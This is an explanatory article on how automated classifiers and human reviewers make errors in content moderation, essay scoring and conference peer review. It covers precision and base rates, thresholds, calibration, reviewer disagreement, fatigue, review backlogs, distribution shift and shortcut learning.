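# How automated classifiers fail in content moderation, grading and review

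## What do these classifiers decide, and how are their errors counted?

An automated classifier is a computer system that assigns an item to a category or gives it a score. The item may be a photograph, a comment, an account or a student's essay, and the category is usually one that somebody wants to act on, such as spam or hate speech. Classifiers now do most routine content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules on what its users post. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them without prior human review, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), which drew on the company's transparency report.

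Outside moderation, schools and testing companies use classifiers to score essays, and some journals and conferences use them to screen or review submitted papers. Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, and teachers and editors act on the estimate. An LLM judge is a large language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns to read and write from huge amounts of text) that grades or compares answers, often those of other AI systems. Chatbot makers also filter users' requests and the chatbot's replies to block, for example, instructions for making a weapon.

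### One post's path through the system

According to Meta (2022), when someone uploads a photograph with a caption to Facebook, an AI model first predicts whether the post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. A separate system then uses that prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human review team.

The prediction is typically a number between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score above which the system acts. A platform can set several thresholds on the same score. For example, it might automatically delete content scoring above 0.95, send content between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Most of Meta's removals are automatic, according to its *How technology detects violations*.

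Meta's software ranks the items awaiting human review so that reviewers first see posts that could lead to harm offline, such as those about terrorism or suicide, and violating posts that are spreading fast, according to the company's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A user's report may never reach a human reviewer, because Meta lets its technology settle reports about any content it can analyse. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community (a "subreddit"). *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how their queue is filled by reports from users and flags from AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts against patterns the moderators have written. On the social network Bluesky, some moderation labels appear within seconds and others take hours or days. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) attributes the fast labels to automation and the slow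 ones to people.

The last step is the appeal. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, lets users contest a decision with the platform and then with an outside dispute body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the law's first two years, platforms reversed around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. Meta has been handing more enforcement to newer AI systems since early 2026, but *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) states that users can still appeal and that people make the final decision on disabled accounts.

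A removal gets no further review unless somebody appeals it. The same is true of a violating post that scored below every threshold, unless somebody reports it, so the pipeline leaves very little record of the violations it missed.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest systems match new items against known ones. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, describes the main techniques. A blocklist stops any comment that contains a listed word. For images and video, platforms compute a short string of characters from each file, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of banned files. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so only exact copies match. A perceptual hash gives similar files similar strings, so it can catch a resized copy but can also produce false matches.

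Matching is quick and works very well for material that no context could excuse, such as known images of child sexual abuse. It works badly where context matters, since the same war footage may come from a human rights group or a terrorist organisation. Meta gives the example of a false health headline. A screenshot of the headline with a menu bar across the top is still false, but a nearly identical image with two words changed is true, and a match loose enough to catch the screenshot may well catch the true version too. Word lists make cruder errors. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from one subreddit's moderation logs in which AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because "tren" was on the list for a banned topic.

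A second kind of system learns from labelled examples. Reviewers mark thousands of posts as "abusive" or "not abusive", and training adjusts the model until it approximates their decisions. Such a model can score a post that matches nothing on a list. It also learns whatever patterns its labels and examples contain, and the results can be odd. Facebook's image model, for example, once mistook pictures of onions for nude body parts.

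The newest kind of classifier is a language model that the operator instructs with a written policy and asks for a decision. Changing the policy means editing the text instead of collecting new labels. Alipour and colleagues tested this approach by giving each model a subreddit's name, description and rules, along with a comment, and asking whether to approve or remove the comment. Such a setup often returns only a yes or no, without a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

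### Counting the mistakes

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags an acceptable item and a false negative when it passes a violating one. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are violating. People often confuse the two. A classifier that has high recall and flags few acceptable items can still have low precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are violating.

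Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 posts violate the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It catches 950 violations and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 posts that follow the rules. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8.7%.

With base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of acceptable items wrongly flagged, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny, so precision is low. The same classifier's precision rises to about 91% where one post in ten violates the rules. Overall accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, can be high even when precision is low. Where one post in a thousand violates the rules, the classifier's accuracy is 99.0%, but a system that never flagged anything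 would reach 99.9%.

The base rate in the example is plausible. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

### What the threshold trades away

Raising the threshold makes a classifier flag fewer items, which usually improves precision but risks missing more of the items it should flag. In the table, which extends the worked example, the middle row repeats the figures above and the other two rows use invented but plausible ones.

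| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 600 | 400 | 999 | 37.5% |

The best row depends on what a flag triggers. If it sends the post to a reviewer, the low threshold means reading some 51,000 posts to find 990 violations. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes the same trade-off for edits on a programming site, where a lower threshold sends reviewers more of the bad edits but saves them less time. If a flag deletes the post, the low threshold removes nearly 50,000 posts that broke no rule. *Automated Content Moderation*, a primer by Chowdhury, a former Facebook specialist, treats the choice between removing innocent posts and missing forbidden ones as unavoidable, although a better classifier can reduce both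 errors.

Tonneau and colleagues tested the best available trained model for each language on real tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, caught much of the hate only at very low precision. Most of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group, and some were tweets that quoted hate to discuss it.

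The same scores were still useful for sorting. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. By a rough calculation from those averages, a reviewer who read only those top-scoring tweets would find hate in about one in 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. That rate is far too low to justify automatic deletion, but it is a large improvement for deciding what a person should read first, which is how Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the models.

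A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the posts that such a classifier scores at 0.9, nine in ten violate the rules. A classifier can rank every post correctly and still be badly calibrated, in which case more than one in ten deletions under a rule like "delete above 0.9" may be wrong.

This failure is easy to produce when violations are rare. Developers often train on data with a far higher share of violations than real traffic, because otherwise there would be too few to learn from. If half the training posts are violations and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a post violates. In real traffic where 1 post in 1,000 violates, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of just under 1%. This assumes that violating posts in training resemble those in real traffic,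 and that acceptable posts do too. Developers can correct for the difference if they know the true base rate. The difference is a form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a classifier and the data it is later used on.

### Who supplies the right answer?

Every figure so far depends on a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. The labels were given in the worked example, but in practice people assign them and often disagree. In the Twitter study, three annotators judged each tweet, and they agreed only moderately on whether a tweet was hateful or merely offensive. EFF, a digital rights group, points to inconsistent and inaccurate labels in languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, for which companies hire few annotators who speak the language.

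When violations are rare, small labelling errors greatly distort a classifier's measured error rates. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are violations, and a perfect classifier flags exactly those. A reviewer labels all the posts, finds every violation, and mistakes 1% of the acceptable posts for violations. The reviewer's labels then contain 10,990 "violations", and the perfect classifier appears to miss about nine in ten of them.

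Platforms mostly measure precision by having experts audit a random sample of decisions. In these audits, "wrong" means inconsistent with the platform's own policy, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) state in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta. A removal can be correct in this sense even if many people think the policy is mistaken. They also show how appeals can give a minimum error rate. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard, provided the reversals are genuine admissions of error. The true figure may be much higher, because many people never appeal.

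The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it leaves "accuracy" undefined. TikTok (2023) held that the relevant measure of its automated removals was the outcome of user appeals. A measure like that can count a wrongful removal as correct if nobody contests it. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 but does not include the method used to calculate it. For the second half of that year, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 97.6% of automated decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". Readers cannot tell whether the figure fell because moderation got worse or because the measure changed.

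Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body, reports an overturn rate of 74% across platforms in cases where it could review the content (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). That rate is compatible with an error rate of 2.4% at one platform because the 2.4% covers all automated removals, while the 74% covers only disputes that users cared enough to take outside, some of them about posts that a platform had left up. Neither figure measures recall. Inconsistent reporting was still on the agenda when regulators and platforms met on 2 December 2026 at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

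Some apparent errors are really disputes between moderators. We can estimate how many on Reddit, because some subreddits publish their moderation logs. In a study that appeared in January 2026, Alipour and colleagues collected 4.3 million actions from 24 of these subreddits over the five years ending in November 2022. They called a case disputed when at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of all actions, and 46% of those involved at least one bot.

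Those bot disputes look mostly like plain mistakes. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95% of the time, and when a human made the final decision, the usual sequence was a bot removal followed directly by a human approval. Many of the removals came from keyword filters, so they are weak evidence about trained models. Alipour and colleagues also measured how much a comment's text helped a model predict the final outcome. Bot disputes were easier to predict from the text than undisputed human decisions. Disputes among humans were harder, which fits the idea that they depend on intent, context and local custom (whole panels of reviewers can split in the same way).

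There are reasons to be cautious about the one-in-seven figure. The subreddits had volunteered for public logging and were mainly political or controversial. Bulk actions, such as taking down a whole thread and later restoring it, make up about 40% of the log, and restoring a thread is not really a disagreement about each comment in it. The paper also reports that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, which is hard to reconcile with the 46% figure.

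The study had no better reference label, so it used the last action in each case. The strongest of the six language models tested, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes among humans. These scores are macro-F1, which averages a combination of precision and recall over the two possible verdicts. Coin-tossing would score about 0.5 on a sample balanced like this one. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation for the low score on disputes, because Llama did just as badly on undisputed bot decisions, and all six models are now old. Still, whenever a model agreed with a moderator whose decision a colleague later reversed, the study counted an error.

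## How do human reviewers go wrong, and what catches their errors?

People supply most reference labels and usually correct classifiers' errors. But people also make mistakes, and psychologists have been measuring them since the 1940s, starting with jobs that consist of watching for rare events.

### Long watches and rare targets

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his laboratory version of the job, people watched a clock hand for more than two hours and reported the rare moments when it moved irregularly. Even highly motivated people made mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, and they missed more as the session went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A history of the research,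 *The vigilance decrement*, describes a later experiment in which responses also slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption.

A content moderator has an easier task than Mackworth's subjects in one respect, because a post stays on the screen until the moderator decides, while Mackworth's signal was gone in a moment. Radiologists are in the same position as moderators, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. But people searching still images miss targets more often when targets are rare. In a study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies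 that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

Real targets can be even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and Tonneau and colleagues found a similar share of hateful posts (0.29%) in a day of tweets. Most moderation queues contain a much higher share of violations because a classifier or a user has already picked out the items. The effect should be worst for staff who check random samples of unflagged posts, and these checks are the most direct way to find what a classifier has missed.

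Part of the explanation may be that people have something like a threshold for raising the alarm. Someone who has just seen two hundred harmless images has good reason to expect another, and may demand stronger evidence before flagging one. A detection rate can't distinguish a higher threshold from poorer perception, as *Beyond detection rate* argues. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that raised the detection of rare targets was bursts of trials in which targets were common and the searchers learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, as they would if people had simply lowered their thresholds.

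Inattention also contributes to errors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering caused most of the misses. If so, a short break might help more than changing the mix of items.

### Do judgments get worse over a shift?

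Decision fatigue is the tendency to make mentally easier choices the longer one works without a break. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, most of them on parole requests. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, nearly none by the end, and about 65% again after the break.

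Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the default, which is to keep the prisoner where he is. Refusing was less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.21 minutes on average, compared with 7.37 for favourable ones, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

This reading holds only if strong and weak cases were equally likely to come up at any point in a session. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that they weren't. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes the dispute. The panel tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and it usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. They made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they controlled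 for legal representation, but they didn't report whether it shrank.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar fall in favourable rulings before a break. His simulated judge hears cases in random order, makes no errors, and won't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge tends to leave them for the next session. With five minutes to go, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, a case started then has only about a 13% chance of a favourable ruling. Danziger and colleagues had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session from their analysis, and in the simulations dropping those cases made the fall steeper.

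The size of the effect was itself a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniel Lakens remarked that if hunger did this to people, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, while an experiment on mental depletion repeated in 23 laboratories found a difference of 0.04.

Some of the effect does seem to be real. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same parole setting, covering 804 rulings on 82 days between 2005 and 2008, this time without cutting off the ends of sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 60% to about 30%. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners heard later had lawyers less often. But with lawyers and other features of the case held constant, each further case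 since the last break still lowered a prisoner's chances by 1.38 percentage points, or about 12 points between the first case and the tenth. Meier and colleagues also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time management was the main cause.

Two of the four researchers worked on the original study, so an independent replication would be useful. For now, the decline between breaks looks real, but moderate rather than a drop to zero, and nobody has shown that hunger causes it. This matters because legal writers regularly cite hungry judges as an argument for bringing in software, as Chatziathanasiou documents.

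The evidence on clinicians is mixed. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises earlier studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift wore on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* cites work in which nurses referred more callers to someone else the longer they went without a break. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for the effect in a similar job, at a national telephone advice service, and didn't find it. They object that most of the positive findings come from analyses of existing records, with no hypotheses fixed in advance. Patients who come late may also differ from those who come early, a problem the parole research shares. None of these studies followed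 content moderators or essay graders, so fatigue over a shift is a reasonable worry in those jobs but hasn't been established.

### The same paper before two committees

Even fresh, careful reviewers disagree, and machine learning conferences have measured how much. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

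| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same share if committees had drawn lots | about 75% | about 77% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of what they saw. They agreed far less often on the papers that at least one committee accepted, and agreement was lower still in smaller categories. In 2021 the committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special prominence and agreed on only 3. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical review, which is probably the part of peer review most like content moderation, and again agreed on only 3.

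Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers. If a borderline rejection counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, and a borderline acceptance as agreeing with a rejection, the inconsistency in 2021 drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: an assessment shared by all of the paper's reviewers, an offset for how generous the reviewer is in general, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed the offset, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that the other reviewers didn't share. They also compared the scores with citations over the next seven years, a rough measure of merit. The scores of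 accepted papers didn't predict citations, but those of rejected papers were somewhat related to them. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising weak papers and poor at recognising strong ones.

Human reviewers of the same paper also mostly raise different criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms, and measured a 3.1% overlap between pairs of human reviewers. By another measure, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's points.

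Reviewers' verdicts may be unreliable even when they are confident. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted papers to the journals that had already published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the duplication. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method.

### What a backlog does

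Human review is slow, and delay gets worse in a way that catches managers out. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random moments, review times vary at random, and the team works like one fast reviewer. The average time an item spends in the system, waiting and review together, is then

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in items per hour. Take a team that can handle 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds. If 90 arrive each hour, an item takes 1/10 of an hour on average, which is six minutes. If 99 arrive, it takes a full hour. A 10% rise in work has made the delay ten times as long. Above 100 the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles: at 110 arrivals an hour, it grows by ten items every hour for as long as the rush lasts.

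The formula also explains why hurrying is so tempting. If the team with 99 arrivals spends 10% less time on each item, its capacity rises to about 111 and the average delay falls from an hour to five minutes. The delay figures don't show what the reviewers skipped. Cortes and Lawrence report that late reviews at NeurIPS in 2014 were shorter, with higher scores and lower stated confidence.

Managers can also cope by ranking the queue, limiting what comes in, or accepting less judgment on each item. Meta ranks its queue so that urgent items move quickly, while the rest may wait indefinitely. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language technology, has capped authors at 20 papers since October 2026.

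When the number of papers reviewed at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 18,791 for 2026 to 40,458 for 2027, the average number of reviews per paper fell from about 3.9 to 3.1, and the rating scale went from six levels to four. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulated the effect with a model fitted to the public ratings. It counts a paper as good if it would rank in the top 32% by the part of the judgment that reviewers share. In the model, the share of accepted papers that were good fell from 63.9% to 58.5%. Of those 5.4 percentage points, 4.7 came from fewer reviews and a coarser scale. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of all papers tie at the cutoff.

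Carelessness doesn't seem to have been the problem, at least in the earlier years of growth. The number of papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses final scores for 2017 to 2025, estimates that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, and finds no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues did find a decline in the first-round ratings of those years, but it came from papers bunching together near the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion can change the outcome.

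### What the usual safeguards assume

The case for breaks and task rotation is that errors build up gradually and rest clears them. The vigilance experiments support this, and so does the rebound in parole rates after a break, though there are doubts about that study. Rest won't help much with errors that occur because the target is rare or the reviewer misunderstands the rules. Breaks also help only if people take them, and surveys cited in *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* found that 77% of British general practitioners take no breaks during a clinic session.

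The more independent two readers' errors are, the more the second reader helps. If each misses 30% of violations, both miss the same violation 9% of the time when their misses are independent, but 30% of the time when they always miss the same ones, so the second reader adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *c*, both miss a share *m*² + *cm*(1 − *m*), so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 19.5% of violations uncaught. A second reader can also increase wrongful removals. If a flag from either reader is enough to remove a post, two readers who each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable posts, independently of each other, will together remove nearly 2%.

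Human reviewers' errors are partly independent, as the large personal share in NeurIPS scores suggests, but reviewers can also share a bias. In an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, described in *Publishing Without Journals*, reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous people and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't. A second reviewer who sees the same names is likely to lean the same way, so hiding the names does more good than adding reviewers.

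Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to each other. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during author replies and discussion. Some of that rise may reflect what reviewers learned from the replies. But at NeurIPS 2021, where two separate committees scored the same papers, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion within each committee hardly brought the two closer together. This is a good reason to have a second reviewer decide before seeing the first verdict.

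Cortes and Lawrence point out another benefit of independence. When reviewers err in different ways, no single type of paper gets rejected every time, and an author treated unfairly by one committee has a fair chance with the next.

An appeal corrects an error only if the person harmed notices it, thinks it worth contesting, and gets a reviewer who doesn't repeat it. Appeals mostly correct false positives, since a person whose violating post stays up has no reason to complain. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. By the 2021 figures, a rejected NeurIPS paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by a different committee, with no new evidence. When judgments vary this much, some appeals succeed only because a different reviewer decides them.

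When a supervisor spot-checks a sample of each reviewer's decisions, a problem is likely to be caught only if it causes errors often enough, and for long enough, to show up in the sample. Suppose a moderator decides 400 posts a day, a supervisor rereads 20 of the week's decisions, and the moderator's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. The expected number of errors in the sample rises from one to three. One such week could be bad luck, but three in a row would be hard to miss. The supervisor would probably not notice a lapse that lasted a single afternoon.

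By the end of those three weeks, the moderator has made about 600 more wrong decisions than usual. These errors harm the people affected, but one moderator can only decide so many cases, and colleagues have meanwhile been deciding others in their own way. That limit doesn't apply to a mistake in the written guidance that every moderator follows, or in a program that decides every case.

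## Why does a classifier that passed its tests fail in use?

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they set aside at random before training. A good score on this held-out test suggests only that the classifier will do about as well, on average, on future items from the same source. But real traffic changes, and a classifier with a good average score can still fail completely on one type of item. Some classifiers also score well by using methods that don't work outside the test.

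### Changes in the data

Let *x* be an item, such as a post, and *y* its correct label. Covariate shift is a change in which items arrive and how often, written P(*x*). Label shift is a change in how common each label is, written P(*y*). Concept drift is a change in how likely a given item is to deserve a given label, written P(*y*|*x*), because what the label means has changed. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as risks for any classifier in use.

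Under covariate shift, P(*x*) changes while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. People post about new subjects or in new styles, but the correct verdict on any given post stays the same. The overall error rate is the sum of P(*x*) × *e*(*x*) over all types of item, where *e*(*x*) is the error rate on type *x*. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of plain posts wrong and 30% of sarcastic ones. If sarcastic posts grow from 5% to 40% of traffic, its overall error rate rises from 3.4% to 13.2%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

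New words can make a classifier fail in use, even when they mean the same as the old ones. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a recently coined word. Six models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that language models predict text from nearby years better than text from distant ones. It also shows that they do worse on text written after their training data than on text written before it, and deployed classifiers always have to handle the later text.

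Under label shift, P(*y*) changes, but violating posts and acceptable posts each look the same as before. Recall and the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged therefore stay the same, while precision rises and falls with the base rate. The classifier in the earlier example catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts. During a spam wave in which 1% of posts violate the rules, its precision is 49%. When the wave ends and the base rate falls to 0.1%, its precision drops to 8.7%. A platform that switched on automatic deletion during the wave would then delete more than ten acceptable posts for each violating one.

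If a test set contains a larger share of violations than real traffic, a classifier's flags will be correct less often in use than in the test. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports precision and recall of 82% on a test in which half the tweets were hateful, and warns that real traffic may contain thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. If one tweet in a thousand were hateful, about one flag in 216 would be correct.

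*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well public hate-speech models performed on test data and on random tweets. The models' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on sentences written to test such models, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of the fall is due to the rarity of hate speech in random tweets, because a classifier that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the share that were hateful. The content also differed. Hate in the academic datasets often targeted different groups from hate in the random tweets, and nearly a third of the random tweets that the models scored highest were offensive but not hateful.

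Under concept drift, P(*y*|*x*) changes, so the correct label for the same words changes. For example, Chinese internet users have turned "Android" into an insult for people they consider poor or low-class. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 such terms and tested moderation tools on 490 toxic sentences containing them. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught 5.9%. Baidu's moderation service caught none, but it also missed every openly toxic sentence in a comparison set, so we can't infer much about slang from its result.

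Newer language models did far better. Gemini 3 Flash caught 91.8%, and a small model that Cui and colleagues trained to look up unfamiliar terms on the web caught 92.9%. Real posts are probably harder, since a language model wrote the test sentences. The researchers kept only terms whose toxic meaning appeared on the first page of search results, which favours a model that searches the web.

Hate-speech classifiers tend to do much worse on posts from a period far from their training data, according to studies cited in *HALTT* (2026). Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most got worse at detecting the hateful ones. Even the best, GPT-4o, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The researchers blame words like "gammon", which once meant only ham and became a political insult. Changing language may not explain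 all of the decline, however.

But hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, falling from about half to about 30%. These shares are inferred from one model that never caught a hateful post, using its scores on the other posts. Given those shares, GPT-4o caught roughly 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while the share of other posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of its fall in F1 therefore came from the smaller share of hateful posts, a change known as label shift.

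*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) gives a clearer example of changing signals, though from outside moderation. It follows a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 after 52 weeks without retraining. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that some of its cues had come to predict the opposite outcome. Retraining every quarter recovered much of the loss.

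A platform can also cause concept drift suddenly by rewriting its policy. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that moderators had labelled for hostility between men and women. A policy revision that added exemptions changed the labels on 20% of the same posts. A fine-tuned model's precision and recall both fell from about 77% to 65%, roughly as expected if it had kept applying the old policy.

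In principle, a language model that works from a written policy avoids this, because the operator can edit the text. In the same experiment, a model that relied only on the policy text fell from about 50% to 46%, a small drop, but it was much worse to begin with. Lu and colleagues' system, which copies the verdicts given to similar past cases, stayed at about 83%, but it needed new labels for the affected cases.

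Other evidence on editing the prompt is mixed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models and moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prompt instructions are too unreliable to guarantee that a model applies the rules. But *CoPE* (2025) reports that a fairly small model can apply a new policy without retraining. Its developers trained it on policies that contradicted each other, so it couldn't answer correctly if it ignored the policy text.

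### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspected cancers. A held-out test won't expose this problem, because the test photographs have the same ink marks and a model that uses them will score higher.

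In the best-known case in moderation, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel in June 2020 for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within a day. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that talk of black against white was to blame. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate-speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. They checked 1,000 of the flagged comments by hand and found that 82.4% weren't hate speech, including "White's attack on Black is brutal."

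That percentage is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. The classifiers flagged only 1.25% and 0.43% of the comments, and when real hate is rare, most flags can be wrong even if a classifier uses no shortcut. The wording of the flagged comments is stronger evidence, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh didn't test whether changing "black" and "white" to other colours would change the verdicts.

Current language models were trained on a lot of text about chess and would probably classify these comments well. Their shortcuts are likely to be subtler, such as treating rudeness as a sign of hate. Older models may have done this too, since many of the top-scored tweets in *HateDay* were offensive but not hateful.

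Older automated essay scorers learned from human marks, and critics complained that they rewarded length and rare words. Length was an obvious thing to learn because it tracks human scores closely. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two in 1,000 essays by American school students. A formula that used only word count, tuned on 100 essays, agreed with human scores at 0.69 on a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more heavily. Two human scorers agree at about 0.745 on the same statistic.

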